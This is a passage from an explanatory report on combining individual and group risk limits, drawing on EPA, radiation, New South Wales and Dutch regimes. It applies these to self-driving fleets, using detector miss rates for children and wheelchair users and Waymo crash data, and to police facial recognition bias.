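The individual in the first step is a hypothetical person who breathes the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, spread evenly over those years, is about 1.4 in a million per year. The EPA's ceiling is therefore about 70 times lower per year than HSE's general limit for the public, although both are written as 1 in 10,000. The EPA's ceiling also refers to developing cancer, which is not always fatal.

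The EPA aims to limit risk to 1 in a million, but it doesn't have to meet that goal for every person. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's decision not to tighten standards for part of the chemical industry, even though some people's estimated risk exceeded that level.

Counting people above a line can favour the wrong intervention. Suppose one filter would cut the lifetime cancer risk of 30,000 people from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million. It would move all of them below the line but prevent only 0.006 cases. Another filter would cut the risk of 10,000 people from 60 to 30 in a million, which would prevent 0.3 cases, 50 times as many, without moving anyone below the line. The EPA therefore has good reason to consider the number of cases and the size of individual risks as well as the number of people above the line.

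The EPA's reviews have often included demographic analyses. These compare the people living near the plants, and those whose estimated risk exceeds 1 in a million, with the national population by characteristics such as race, age and income. They can show that a group bears a disproportionate share of a risk that is within the individual ceiling. But the EPA has no threshold for acceptable disproportion, so the analysis does not by itself change the outcome.

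The analyses also supported a 1994 executive order on disproportionate environmental harm to minority and low-income communities. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the two-step test has a separate legal basis in the Clean Air Act.

Demographic analyses mainly show who lives where pollution is high, not who is more easily harmed by it. The EPA accounts for some differences in sensitivity in its toxicity estimates. For some carcinogens that damage DNA, it assumes by default that exposure is ten times as potent before age 2, and three times as potent from 2 to 16, as it is later in life. Over a 70-year exposure, this raises the estimated risk by about two-thirds. Averaging over a lifetime works tolerably well for childhood sensitivity, because everyone goes through childhood, but it would not represent someone with a lifelong condition that makes them more sensitive.

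### Radiation protection: reducing the total within individual bounds

Radiation protection has the most explicit method for stopping a low total from concentrating harm on a few people. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice underlies most national rules, set out three principles in its 2007 recommendations:

- Justification: a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
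- Optimisation: the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, considering economic and social factors.
- Dose limits: no individual's total dose from regulated sources should exceed a fixed limit, except for patients receiving medical treatment.

Justification resembles a net-benefit test, but an activity that passes it must still satisfy the other two principles.

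Radiation doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for how harmful different kinds of radiation are to different organs. The ICRP recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year for the public and an average of 20 mSv a year over five years for workers. The European Union's 2013 directive on radiation protection sets the same limit for the public. The ICRP estimates that the risk of fatal cancer is roughly 5% per 1,000 mSv, so a year at the public limit adds about 50 in a million to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer.

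Optimisation often involves the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's individual doses. Suppose a power station can carry out a repair in two ways. Rotating 100 workers would give each of them 1 mSv, for a collective dose of 100 person-mSv. Sending in two specialists would give each of them 30 mSv, for a collective dose of 60 person-mSv. The second plan has the lower collective dose, but two people receive all of it.

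The ICRP uses a dose constraint, an upper bound on the dose that one source may give an individual, which planners apply before comparing options. With a constraint of 10 mSv for the job, the station would have to reject the second plan even though its total dose is lower. The ICRP explains that constraints keep optimisation from producing severely inequitable results.

Dose constraints are lower than the overall dose limits because a person may receive radiation from several sources. For example, the ICRP recommends a constraint of about 0.3 mSv a year for public exposure from radioactive waste disposal, which leaves room for other sources under the 1 mSv limit. A constraint is a planning tool, so exceeding it means that the planner has to reconsider the protection, but does not in itself breach a dose limit.

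For the public, the ICRP uses a "representative person", whose habits and location are typical of the more highly exposed members of the population. Assessors calculate doses for different age groups because children breathe, eat and absorb radioactive material differently from adults. The ICRP also advises that once a worker declares a pregnancy, the additional dose to the fetus should not exceed about 1 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy. These measures adjust for age and pregnancy but do not set an individual limit for every person who is more sensitive to radiation.

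Optimisation, the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, is now politically contested in the United States. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on this principle.

### Stricter rules for schools and hospitals

New South Wales gives places with vulnerable occupants a lower numerical limit. *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 4* (New South Wales Department of Planning, 2011) suggests a maximum yearly death risk of 0.5 in a million for hospitals, schools, childcare centres and housing for old people. The figure is 1 in a million for other housing, 5 for shops and offices, 10 for sports grounds and 50 for industrial sites.

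The department reasons that patients, schoolchildren and old people are more vulnerable to an accident and less able to escape, but it does not explain why their limit should be half the usual one. If these people were five times as likely as an average adult to die in the same accident, a calculated risk of 0.5 in a million for an average adult would mean 2.5 in a million for them. They would then be less well protected than people in ordinary housing, where the limit is 1 in a million. A stricter limit makes up for greater vulnerability only if it is reduced by the same factor, which in this example would mean a fifth of the usual limit.

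Like HSE, the department justifies its figure of 1 in a million partly because it is small compared with the total risk of death. But children's total risk is much lower than the average person's. In the department's figures for the United Kingdom in 1999, the yearly risk for children aged 5 to 14 was 145 in a million for boys and 115 for girls. An extra 1 in a million therefore raises a child's risk at that age by 0.7% to 0.9%, compared with about 0.01% for the average person.

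Limits on deaths can also miss injuries to sensitive people, so the department adds criteria for injury. For example, it allows toxic gas in residential and sensitive areas to reach, at most ten times in a million years, a level that would seriously injure sensitive members of the community.

New South Wales divides societal risk into three bands. Risk in the lowest band is considered insignificant if the activity meets the individual risk criteria, while an activity in the highest band is considered undesirable even if it meets them. In the middle band, the emphasis is on reducing risk as far as possible. But the department calls these bands provisional, and it treats its numerical criteria in general as targets that planning authorities weigh against social and economic benefits. The stricter limit for schools therefore has less legal force than the Dutch limit.

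The Dutch decree takes another approach. It keeps the same limit of 1 in a million for "very vulnerable" buildings but allows fewer exceptions. The regional environmental agency OFGV gives day nurseries and care institutions as examples of such buildings. The decree protects them in several ways:

- Other vulnerable buildings may face a risk of 1 in 100,000 for up to three years, but very vulnerable buildings may not.
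- For many hazardous activities, the safety distance runs to the edge of the outdoor area that occupants use, such as a playground, and not just to the wall of the building.
- A municipality may usually waive extra building requirements in areas at risk of fire or explosion, but not where it allows a very vulnerable building.
- Very vulnerable buildings may not stand inside designated industrial risk areas.

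These rules address the difficulty of escaping more directly than a lower risk limit does. But they depend on vulnerable people being in identifiable buildings. A disabled person in an ordinary house gets only the protection the decree gives everyone else there.

### Comparing the ways to combine limits

A risk of 1 in a million means something different in almost every regime. In the Netherlands it is a yearly chance of death at a fixed place, for the FAA it is a chance of death or serious injury per launch, and for the EPA it is a lifetime chance of cancer. Copying the number without its unit could change the level of protection many times over.

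The limit on individual risk is usually firmer than the limit on group risk. Dutch planners must observe the individual limit but need only weigh group risk, and radiation planners must keep individual doses within bounds while they reduce the total dose. One practical reason is that group risk depends on more than the operator's conduct. South Holland's executive notes that group risk around a plant depends on the hazard and the number of people nearby, so new housing can raise it even if the plant stays the same. A rocket operator, by contrast, can estimate the total risk of a single launch and postpone the flight if it is too high.

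| Regime | Unit of risk | Who the individual is | How the limits combine | What protects vulnerable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch hazardous sites | Yearly chance of death at a place; chance of an accident killing ten or more | An unprotected person who never leaves the spot | The individual limit binds; authorities weigh group risk | The same number, with fewer exceptions and extra building rules |
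| Dutch flood defences | Yearly chance that a dike section fails | A resident behind the dike, allowing for evacuation | The strictest of three results sets the standard | The same minimum for everyone; no separate figure |
| US space launches | Deaths and serious injuries per launch | The member of the public at highest risk | Both limits bind | No separate figure |
| US toxic air pollutants | Lifetime chance of cancer | Someone who breathes the highest concentration for 70 years | A presumptive ceiling, then as many people as feasible below 1 in a million | Extra weight for childhood exposure to some carcinogens |
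| Radiation protection | Dose in mSv, usually per year | A representative of the more highly exposed people | Planners reduce total dose within individual constraints and limits | Doses by age group; a stricter bound during pregnancy |
| New South Wales hazardous sites | Yearly chance of death at a place; F-N bands | A person continuously present at the spot | Authorities weigh both as guidance | Half the housing limit for schools and hospitals; injury criteria for sensitive people |

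## Finding out which groups bear the risk

Before a regulator can limit a group's risk, someone has to decide which groups to measure. They can base that choice on the law, on knowledge of who is physically vulnerable, or on a search of the system's failures.

### Choosing the groups

Anti-discrimination law provides a ready-made list of groups to check. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes race, sex, age, pregnancy, family status and disability among the attributes that fairness researchers usually consider. A developer can't remove groups from a legal list because its product performs badly for them. But legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent unfair treatment in areas such as jobs and housing, so the laws don't cover being short or walking slowly, which can affect a pedestrian's risk.

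Choosing groups by physical vulnerability fills some of these gaps. An assessor asks who is hard to see, who can't get out of the way quickly and who is likely to die if a car hits them. Among pedestrians, these groups include young children, elderly people and wheelchair users. As with HSE's hypothetical people, the assessor can do this before the system has harmed anyone. But most knowledge about vulnerable road users comes from crashes with human drivers, and software can fail in other ways.

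In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) recounts that the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and changed its predictions of where she would go. People who push bicycles are not a protected group under anti-discrimination law, and few assessors would have listed them as a vulnerable group.

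Searching the failures themselves can reveal a group like this. The search has four steps:

1. Collect cases in which the system failed and comparable cases in which it succeeded.
2. Label both for features that might matter, such as posture, distance, lighting and anything that hides part of the person.
3. Compare the failure rates with and without each feature, then test the worst results on new data, because some features will look bad by chance.
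4. Find out which people have those features most often.

The last step is necessary because a feature, such as standing still at a kerb, doesn't by itself identify a group of people. Everyone does this sometimes, but some people wait much longer than others.

Features can also combine, and Pathiraja and colleagues define groups by several attributes and conditions at once, such as white girls in dark, foggy weather. The number of groups grows quickly. Three attributes with two values each, two kinds of lighting and two kinds of weather make 32 groups, and many of them are too small for a reliable result.

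Researchers often study whichever groups they can label. Li and colleagues left out disability because they could not identify it consistently in images from vehicle cameras. Many disabilities are hard to identify this way, but a wheelchair is usually visible, so a study of wheelchair users alone should be easier.

### From exposure to death

A developer can measure how often its software fails to detect members of a group, but a limit on individual risk concerns how often they die. As Pathiraja and colleagues explain, an automated vehicle first detects the objects around it and then uses the results to predict movements, plan a path and control the car. A detection error can therefore carry through to a collision. The yearly risk is the product of four quantities:

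risk of death = dangerous encounters per year × chance that the vehicle misses the person × chance that a miss leads to a collision × chance that the collision is fatal

Here, a dangerous encounter is one in which the vehicle is on course to hit a person, and a miss is a failure to detect that person in time to avoid them. The invented figures below would produce the group rates of Design 1, the self-driving fleet in the invented city.

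| Group | Dangerous encounters per year | Chance of a miss | Chance that a miss leads to a collision | Chance that the collision is fatal | Yearly risk per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Children | 10 | 3 in 100,000 | 50% | 10% | 15 |
| Wheelchair users | 40 | 1 in 100,000 | 75% | 40% | 120 |

Children differ from adults only in having a higher miss rate, which triples their risk. Wheelchair users have the same miss rate as adults but 24 times the risk. In this example they have more dangerous encounters because they take longer to cross and sometimes have to use the road where a kerb has no ramp. They are also less able to move aside at the last moment, and a collision is more likely to kill them. A test that compared only miss rates would find a problem for children but none for wheelchair users, whose risk is eight times as high as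 a child's.

A higher miss rate doesn't always mean a higher risk either. If children had only a third as many dangerous encounters as adults, perhaps because adults accompany them, their risk would be 5 per million, the same as an adult's.

Knowing which step causes the difference also helps in choosing a remedy. Better detection would bring these children's risk down to the adult level. Better detection alone could do the same for wheelchair users only if it cut their miss rate to about 1 in 2.4 million. Lower speeds near crossings might do more, because they reduce both the chance of a collision and the chance that it is fatal.

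Detection errors can also harm people outside the group that the software misperceives. If a vehicle brakes suddenly for a pedestrian who isn't there, it may injure its passengers or cause a crash behind it.

### How often detectors miss children

Li and colleagues measured the second quantity in the chain, the chance of a miss, though only for single photographs. They tested eight detectors trained by other researchers. Four recognise many kinds of object, and four specialise in pedestrians. The test used 8,311 street images from four datasets: CityPersons, EuroCity-Day and EuroCity-Night, from European cities, and BDD100k, from the United States.

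Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as male or female and as adults or children, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This produced gender labels for 16,070 pedestrians and age labels for 20,115. Skin tone labels were available for 3,513 pedestrians, all in BDD100k, because the European images showed few dark-skinned people. The labelled pedestrians were at least 50 pixels tall, with little or nothing in front of them, so the study left out many of the hardest cases.

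A detector draws a box around each person it recognises. Li and colleagues counted a pedestrian as detected if this box matched the correct one closely enough, meaning that the area the two boxes shared was more than half of the total area they covered. The miss rate is the percentage of labelled pedestrians that the detector failed to find. The averages for the eight detectors were:

| Groups compared | Miss rate, first group | Miss rate, second group | Difference in percentage points |
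|---|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |
| Males and females | 20.32% | 21.52% | 1.19 |
| Light-skinned and dark-skinned people | 30.15% | 29.71% | -0.44 |

The detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or 85% higher in relative terms. The paper's summary describes the proportion of undetected children as "20.14% higher", which could mean a relative increase.

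The gap varied between detectors. Faster RCNN, a general object detector, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children, a fivefold difference. PRNet, a pedestrian detector, missed 44.69% of adults and 61.25% of children. PRNet's gap is smaller both in percentage points and as a ratio, but Faster RCNN missed a smaller share of children than PRNet did of adults. Choosing the detector with the smaller gap would mean choosing PRNet, which missed more than twice the share of children that Faster RCNN did.

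All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults when the researchers combined the datasets. The difference was also significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset pairs. Only 591 of the pedestrians were children, so the researchers repeated the analysis with random samples of as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap remained. The imbalance in numbers is therefore unlikely to have caused the result. But sampling fewer adults adds no information about children, and EuroCity-Night contained only 68 of them.

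Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they appear smaller in images, and small objects are harder to detect. If that is right, height may matter more than age. Detectors could then also miss seated people, such as wheelchair users, though the study didn't test this.

The gender gap was small overall but larger at night. In daylight the detectors missed 17.24% of males and 17.32% of females, but at night they missed 33.20% of males and 36.57% of females. Six of the eight detectors had a statistically significant gap at night. Most of the images were taken in daytime, so the night results had little weight in the average. The detectors also missed 63.20% of children in the dark, compared with 37.72% of adults.

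The skin-tone average also hides differences between detectors. Three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often than dark-skinned people, by 2.17 to 3.90 percentage points, while none of the four pedestrian detectors had a significant gap. However, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which detectors were 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence is therefore mixed for skin tone but consistent for children. The same paper cites a 2019 study in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

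### Posture and hidden bodies

Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked for gaps in detection that don't follow legal categories. They used 194,909 images of individual pedestrians from 31 European cities. Software worked out the position of each person's legs and arms from the positions of 17 points on the body, such as the ankles, elbows and eyes. The dataset already recorded which way each person was facing relative to the car. They then compared the miss rates of eight detectors, five specialised in pedestrians and three versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector.

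A detector gives each box a confidence score, and a threshold determines which boxes count. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.47% of pedestrians on average. They did worse for several kinds of pedestrian:

- People with straight legs close together, who are usually standing still, had a miss rate 6.8 percentage points higher than people with bent or open legs.
- People with straight elbows had a miss rate 4.9 points higher than people with a bent elbow, who may be holding a phone or carrying something.
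- People seen from the side had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than people facing away.
- Hiding a joint of the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

The result for side views is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The result for hidden legs matters wherever parked cars hide the legs of people stepping out from behind them.

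In a sample this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference between two proportions. It averaged 0.16 for leg position and about 0.55 for a hidden ankle or knee. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so obstructions deserve more attention than leg position.

The posture gaps remained among people who appeared large in the image, so small size doesn't explain them. The labels don't identify wheelchair users, but the results give a reason to test performance on wheelchair users specifically, because a parked car hides more of a seated person than of a standing one.

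The confidence threshold affected both the overall miss rate and the gaps. With no threshold, YOLOv12-X, the largest of the general detectors, missed 5.52% of pedestrians, and the gap between the two leg positions was 4.6 points. At a threshold of 0.75, it missed 51.31%, and the gap was 15.7 points. A group miss rate is therefore incomplete unless the developer also states the threshold.

More accurate detectors generally had smaller gaps in this study, and Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest average gap. But in Li and colleagues' study, a version of Cascade R-CNN missed 5.12% of adults and 26.57% of children, so a low overall miss rate doesn't guarantee a small gap for every group.

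### Research detectors and deployed vehicles

These studies tested detectors on single camera images. Pathiraja and colleagues note that some automated vehicles rely on cameras alone, while others also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar supplies its own light, so a gap that appears in camera images at night might shrink or disappear in a vehicle that has it. A gap caused by small body size might remain, because a smaller body reflects fewer pulses.

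Vehicles also get more than one chance to detect a person. Suppose a detector had the average miss rates from Li and colleagues' study and examined ten successive images, with each miss independent of the others. It would miss an adult in all ten about once in 1.75 million encounters and a child about once in 3,800. Both risks would be far lower than with a single image, but the child's would be about 460 times the adult's instead of nearly twice. Real misses are not independent, because a child half hidden in one image is usually still half hidden in the next. If all ten images always gave the same result, both risks would be the same as with a single image.

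The absolute miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a robotaxi fails to detect someone. They are mainly useful for identifying groups that a developer should test with its own sensors and software. They also have some direct relevance to deployed software. Li and colleagues point out that Apollo, a platform for self-driving vehicles, uses detectors from the YOLO series, which includes one of the eight detectors they tested.

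Children in street photographs may also be further away or in worse light than the adults, which makes it hard to tell what caused a miss. Pathiraja and colleagues used a driving simulator to control the weather and the pedestrians' characteristics. A developer could use the same method to replace a standing adult with a wheelchair user in an otherwise identical scene.

### Robotaxi crashes by type of road user

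Crash records cover every step from exposure to injury, and they reflect whatever sensors the vehicles have. Waymo publishes the most detailed results. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its number of injury crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

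| Crashes with injuries | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

All three reductions are statistically significant. Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. It doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to get a statistically significant result.

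The expected numbers depend on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers never report. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the police figures accordingly. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and the reduction would still be about 89%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found a large benefit. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The researchers discarded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Among the remaining crashes, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because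 they don't publish how far their vehicles drive without a human driver.

Neither Waymo's comparison nor the institute's summary breaks the results down by age, disability or skin tone, but the pedestrian totals limit how badly a large group could have fared. Waymo had seven pedestrian crashes, compared with 93 expected with human drivers. Even if all seven had injured children, children would be worse off with Waymo only if they accounted for fewer than seven of the 93. But the risk to a group as small as wheelchair users could have tripled without showing in the totals.

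Breaking down injury risk by group would require better records of who was injured. Waymo notes that the federal crash reports it uses give only the most severe injury in each crash, not the number of people injured at each severity level. To compare children's risk with the human baseline, the company would need the ages of injured people in its own crashes and in the police records behind the human figures. It would not need to know how often children cross the road, provided both sets of vehicles drove in the same places at the same times. Children's absolute injury rate is harder to obtain, because it also requires the number of children exposed to the fleet.

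### Police facial recognition

In pedestrian detection, the most dangerous error is usually failing to detect a pedestrian, but in facial recognition, a false match can lead the police to question or arrest an innocent person. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold helps the police find more of the people they are looking for, but it can produce more false matches.

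The same threshold can affect groups very differently. Suppose a face recognition system scores how similar two photos are, and photos of different people rarely score above 0.5 in one group but often score between 0.5 and 0.6 in another. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude nearly all false matches in both groups, but a threshold of 0.5 would let through many in the second group and few in the first.

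The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national measurement institute, evaluated facial recognition for London's Metropolitan Police, including live searches of passers-by and searches of stored images. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups for NEC's NeoFace V4 software at a threshold of 0.6. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software would falsely match about one person in 6,000.

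The National Physical Laboratory (2025) found much less equal results for another system, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which police use to search the Police National Database. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, reports the system's false positive identification rate for three groups. This rate is the share of searches that return a match although the person isn't in the database.

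| Group | False positive identification rate | False results per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black people | 5.5% | 550 |

The rate for Black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, these figures came from a lower setting of the software. The two tests differed in product as well as setting, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

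As with vehicles, several steps separate the software's error from the harm, so these rates do not measure the risk of wrongful arrest. A search can wrongly identify only someone whose photograph is in the database, so exposure depends on whom the police have photographed in custody. An officer then has to accept the match and act on it. If officers reject most false matches, the risk of wrongful arrest could be far lower than the error rate, but a group overrepresented in the database would still have greater exposure.

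The organisation that chooses a system may benefit from its errors. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. The forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it describes as having no statistically significant bias. That result applies only to the thresholds at which the software was tested, so police could not rely on it if they later chose a lower one.

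## Applying individual and societal limits to an AI system

HSE developed its limits mainly for industrial sites, each of which stays in one place under one company's control. Self-driving vehicles move among the public, share streets with competitors' vehicles and can change with every software update. Before applying limits like HSE's to them, a regulator has to define five things:

1. Source: whether the limit covers one vehicle, one operator's fleet or every self-driving vehicle in the area.
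2. Harm: which outcome counts, such as death or serious injury.
3. Exposure: how often, and in what conditions, people encounter the vehicles.
4. Hypothetical persons: whose risk to calculate.
5. Baseline: what to compare the result with.

### Source, harm and exposure

Whether a system passes can depend on what counts as the source of the risk. Design 1, the self-driving fleet in the invented city, gives wheelchair users a yearly risk of 120 per million. With a limit of 100 per million for each operator, a single company running the whole fleet would fail. If three companies each ran a third of the fleet, each would contribute 40 per million and pass, although wheelchair users would face the same total risk.

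Counting all self-driving vehicles as one source closes this loophole, but then no single company is responsible for meeting the limit. The regulator could give each company a share of the limit, much as radiation planners use dose constraints to leave room for other sources, but the shares would have to shrink as new companies arrived.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) state in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* the general principle that a threshold should be stricter the fewer risk scenarios it covers. Their example is US rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 0.00003 each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced these with a combined limit of 0.0001 for all three, which left the permitted total about the same.

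A risk estimate must measure the same harm as the limit it is compared with. HSE's general limits are for deaths, so a developer can't compare them with a rate of collisions or injuries.

Developers usually measure safety per mile or per hour of driving, while HSE's limits apply to a person's risk per year. To calculate that yearly risk, the developer also has to estimate exposure, which is how often each kind of person encounters the vehicles.

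### Hypothetical persons for a vehicle fleet

For a city fleet, the hypothetical persons might include a child who walks to school alone along the busiest road and a wheelchair user who has to use the carriageway where kerbs have no ramps. They might also include someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night, as the victim of the Uber crash in Tempe was.

A person's risk can exceed the limit even when their group's average does not. If the developer reduced the rate for wheelchair users to 90 per million, someone whose type of chair the software rarely recognises could still face a risk well above the limit of 100 per million.

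European vehicle rules already contain something like hypothetical persons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. That is an adult's walking pace, slower than a running child. If a pedestrian moves faster and the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, it may under certain conditions try to reduce the harm instead.

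The rules for automated parking leave more to the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) bases several tests on a "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies. This is the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to, so its size depends on the system's abilities rather than on who uses car parks. However, the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can require additional scenarios, and the system must avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

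### Choosing a baseline

The average human driver is the most common baseline. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a "positive risk balance" as safer than a human driver, usually in terms of deaths. It adds that a credible target should account for whether vulnerable road users face more risk. Railways and other industries use a similar rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), this rule requires a new system to exceed the safety and performance of existing ones.

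Crash records provide figures for average drivers. The stricter "careful and competent" standard that Britain's Department for Transport favours is harder to express as a number, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. In *Automated vehicles*, the department proposes to assess driving behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and rejects a numerical target for several reasons:

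- Early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results.
- Safety varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision data are unreliable.
- Collision figures become available only after the government has authorised a vehicle.

These are good reasons not to rely on crash counts before authorisation. But without numbers, the department would find it hard to tell whether a vehicle caused a "disproportionate" increase in risk to one group.

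The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, also considered comparing self-driving vehicles with a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Whether this standard is stricter depends on who counts as being at fault. If a child runs out too late for any human driver to stop and is killed, the driver is not at fault. A target based only on at-fault crashes would therefore ignore the death, even if better sensors could have prevented it.

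A fixed numerical limit, such as HSE's, does not depend on how well people drive. It also works for an AI system that has no human predecessor. But it can permit more risk than people already face.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists several criteria from other industries, including the railway rule of minimum endogenous mortality. This rule takes the age group with the lowest natural mortality and allows a new system to add only a small fraction to that group's risk. In the 1999 UK figures used by New South Wales planners, girls aged 5 to 14 had a yearly death rate of 115 per million from all causes. If a fleet could add at most a twentieth of that, a fraction chosen only for illustration, the limit would be 5.75 deaths per million a year.

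The table compares Design 1 with four possible standards. It assumes, again for illustration, that careful and competent drivers would kill half as many people in each group as average drivers do. All figures are yearly deaths per million.

| Standard | Adults (Design 1: 5) | Children (Design 1: 15) | Wheelchair users (Design 1: 120) | Whole city (Design 1: 7.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 20: passes | 10: fails | 40: fails | 18.7: passes |
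| Careful and competent driver | 10: passes | 5: fails | 20: fails | 9.35: passes |
| HSE's limit for the public | 100: passes | 100: passes | 100: fails | 100: passes |
| A twentieth of girls' death rate | 5.75: passes | 5.75: fails | 5.75: fails | 5.75: fails |

Using a careful driver instead of an average one as the baseline does not change any of the results here. Checking each group separately matters more, because both baselines approve Design 1 for the city as a whole but reject it for children and wheelchair users. The railway rule rejects Design 1 even on average, but it would also reject human driving for every group.

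### The UK limits applied to Design 1

Under HSE's limits for the public, with the whole fleet as the source, Design 1's average risk of 7.65 per million is in the tolerable region, as are the risks to adults and children. The risk to wheelchair users is 120 per million, which is in the unacceptable region, so the fleet could not operate unless the developer reduced that risk or there were exceptional reasons to allow it.

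The limit identifies the group with the highest risk but requires only a small improvement. Reducing wheelchair users' risk from 120 to 100 per million would prevent one death every five years, and their risk would still be two and a half times what it was under human driving. The limit does nothing for children, whose risk has already risen from 10 to 15 per million. Their risk could rise to the limit of 100, which would mean 15 deaths a year instead of 1.5.

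HSE's limit is too lax to be the only protection, because at 100 per million it is more than five times the city's human-driving average of 18.7. If everyone faced that risk, 100 pedestrians would die each year instead of about 19. HSE chose the figure for large industrial plants, and a technology meant to make roads safer should be able to do better.

Design 1 would fail for children as well as wheelchair users under HSE's stricter benchmark for new nuclear power stations, 10 per million. But a strict benchmark can also block improvements. A design with a risk of 12 per million for adults and wheelchair users and 8 per million for children would fail, although it would make all three groups safer than human driving does.

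The duty to reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP) could help children more than the limit does. Returning their risk to 10 per million would prevent 0.75 deaths a year. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented, preventing these deaths is worth about £1.2 million a year. If costs became grossly disproportionate only at ten times the benefit, the developer would have to spend up to about £12 million a year.

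This duty is stronger for software because a developer can write a correction once and use it everywhere. If the same fleet served 100 such cities, the correction would prevent 75 deaths a year, a benefit valued at about £124 million, and might cost little more than it would for one city. A correction that is too expensive for a small trial could therefore become reasonably practicable, and so compulsory, as the fleet grows.

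### Many separate deaths from one software fault

HSE's societal limit is much harder to transfer, because an F-N curve is based on the number of deaths in each accident. Design 1 kills pedestrians one at a time, so it almost never causes an accident with 50 or more deaths and easily meets HSE's criterion of one such accident in 5,000 years.

Extended down to single deaths (N = 1), HSE's line permits one fatal accident every 100 years. Design 1 would cause fatal accidents at 765 times that rate, and human driving at 1,870 times. The societal limit is therefore either irrelevant to ordinary traffic deaths or impossible to meet.

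An F-N curve also doesn't show when separate accidents have the same cause. Vehicles that run the same software can all have the same fault at once, whereas one human driver's failure to see a wheelchair doesn't make other drivers more likely to make that mistake. If a software fault kills 50 people on 50 streets, the curve counts 50 accidents with one death each.

A regulator could instead limit the number of deaths expected from a common fault before someone corrects it:

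expected deaths = extra deaths per day across the fleet × days until the operator corrects the fault or withdraws the vehicles

Suppose the Design 1 fleet serves 50 cities like the invented one, with 500,000 wheelchair users in total. A faulty update raises their yearly risk of death tenfold, from 120 to 1,200 per million. This adds 540 deaths a year, or about 1.5 a day. If the operator takes 30 days to correct the fault, about 44 extra people die. In a single city, the same fault would cause about 0.9 extra deaths in that time.

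The regulator could treat all 44 deaths as one accident and apply HSE's line. Such a fault would then be allowed at most once in about 4,400 years. If a developer issues 20 updates a year, no more than about 1 in 89,000 updates could contain one. It is hard to see how a developer could show that it meets this limit.

A limit on the consequences alone would be more practical because it would not require estimating how often faults occur. The FAA already lets rocket operators meet a limit of this kind. Suppose a regulator allowed at most one expected death from any foreseeable software fault. The operator in this example would have to correct the fault within about 16 hours. If it first installed the update in only 2% of vehicles, it would have about 34 days.

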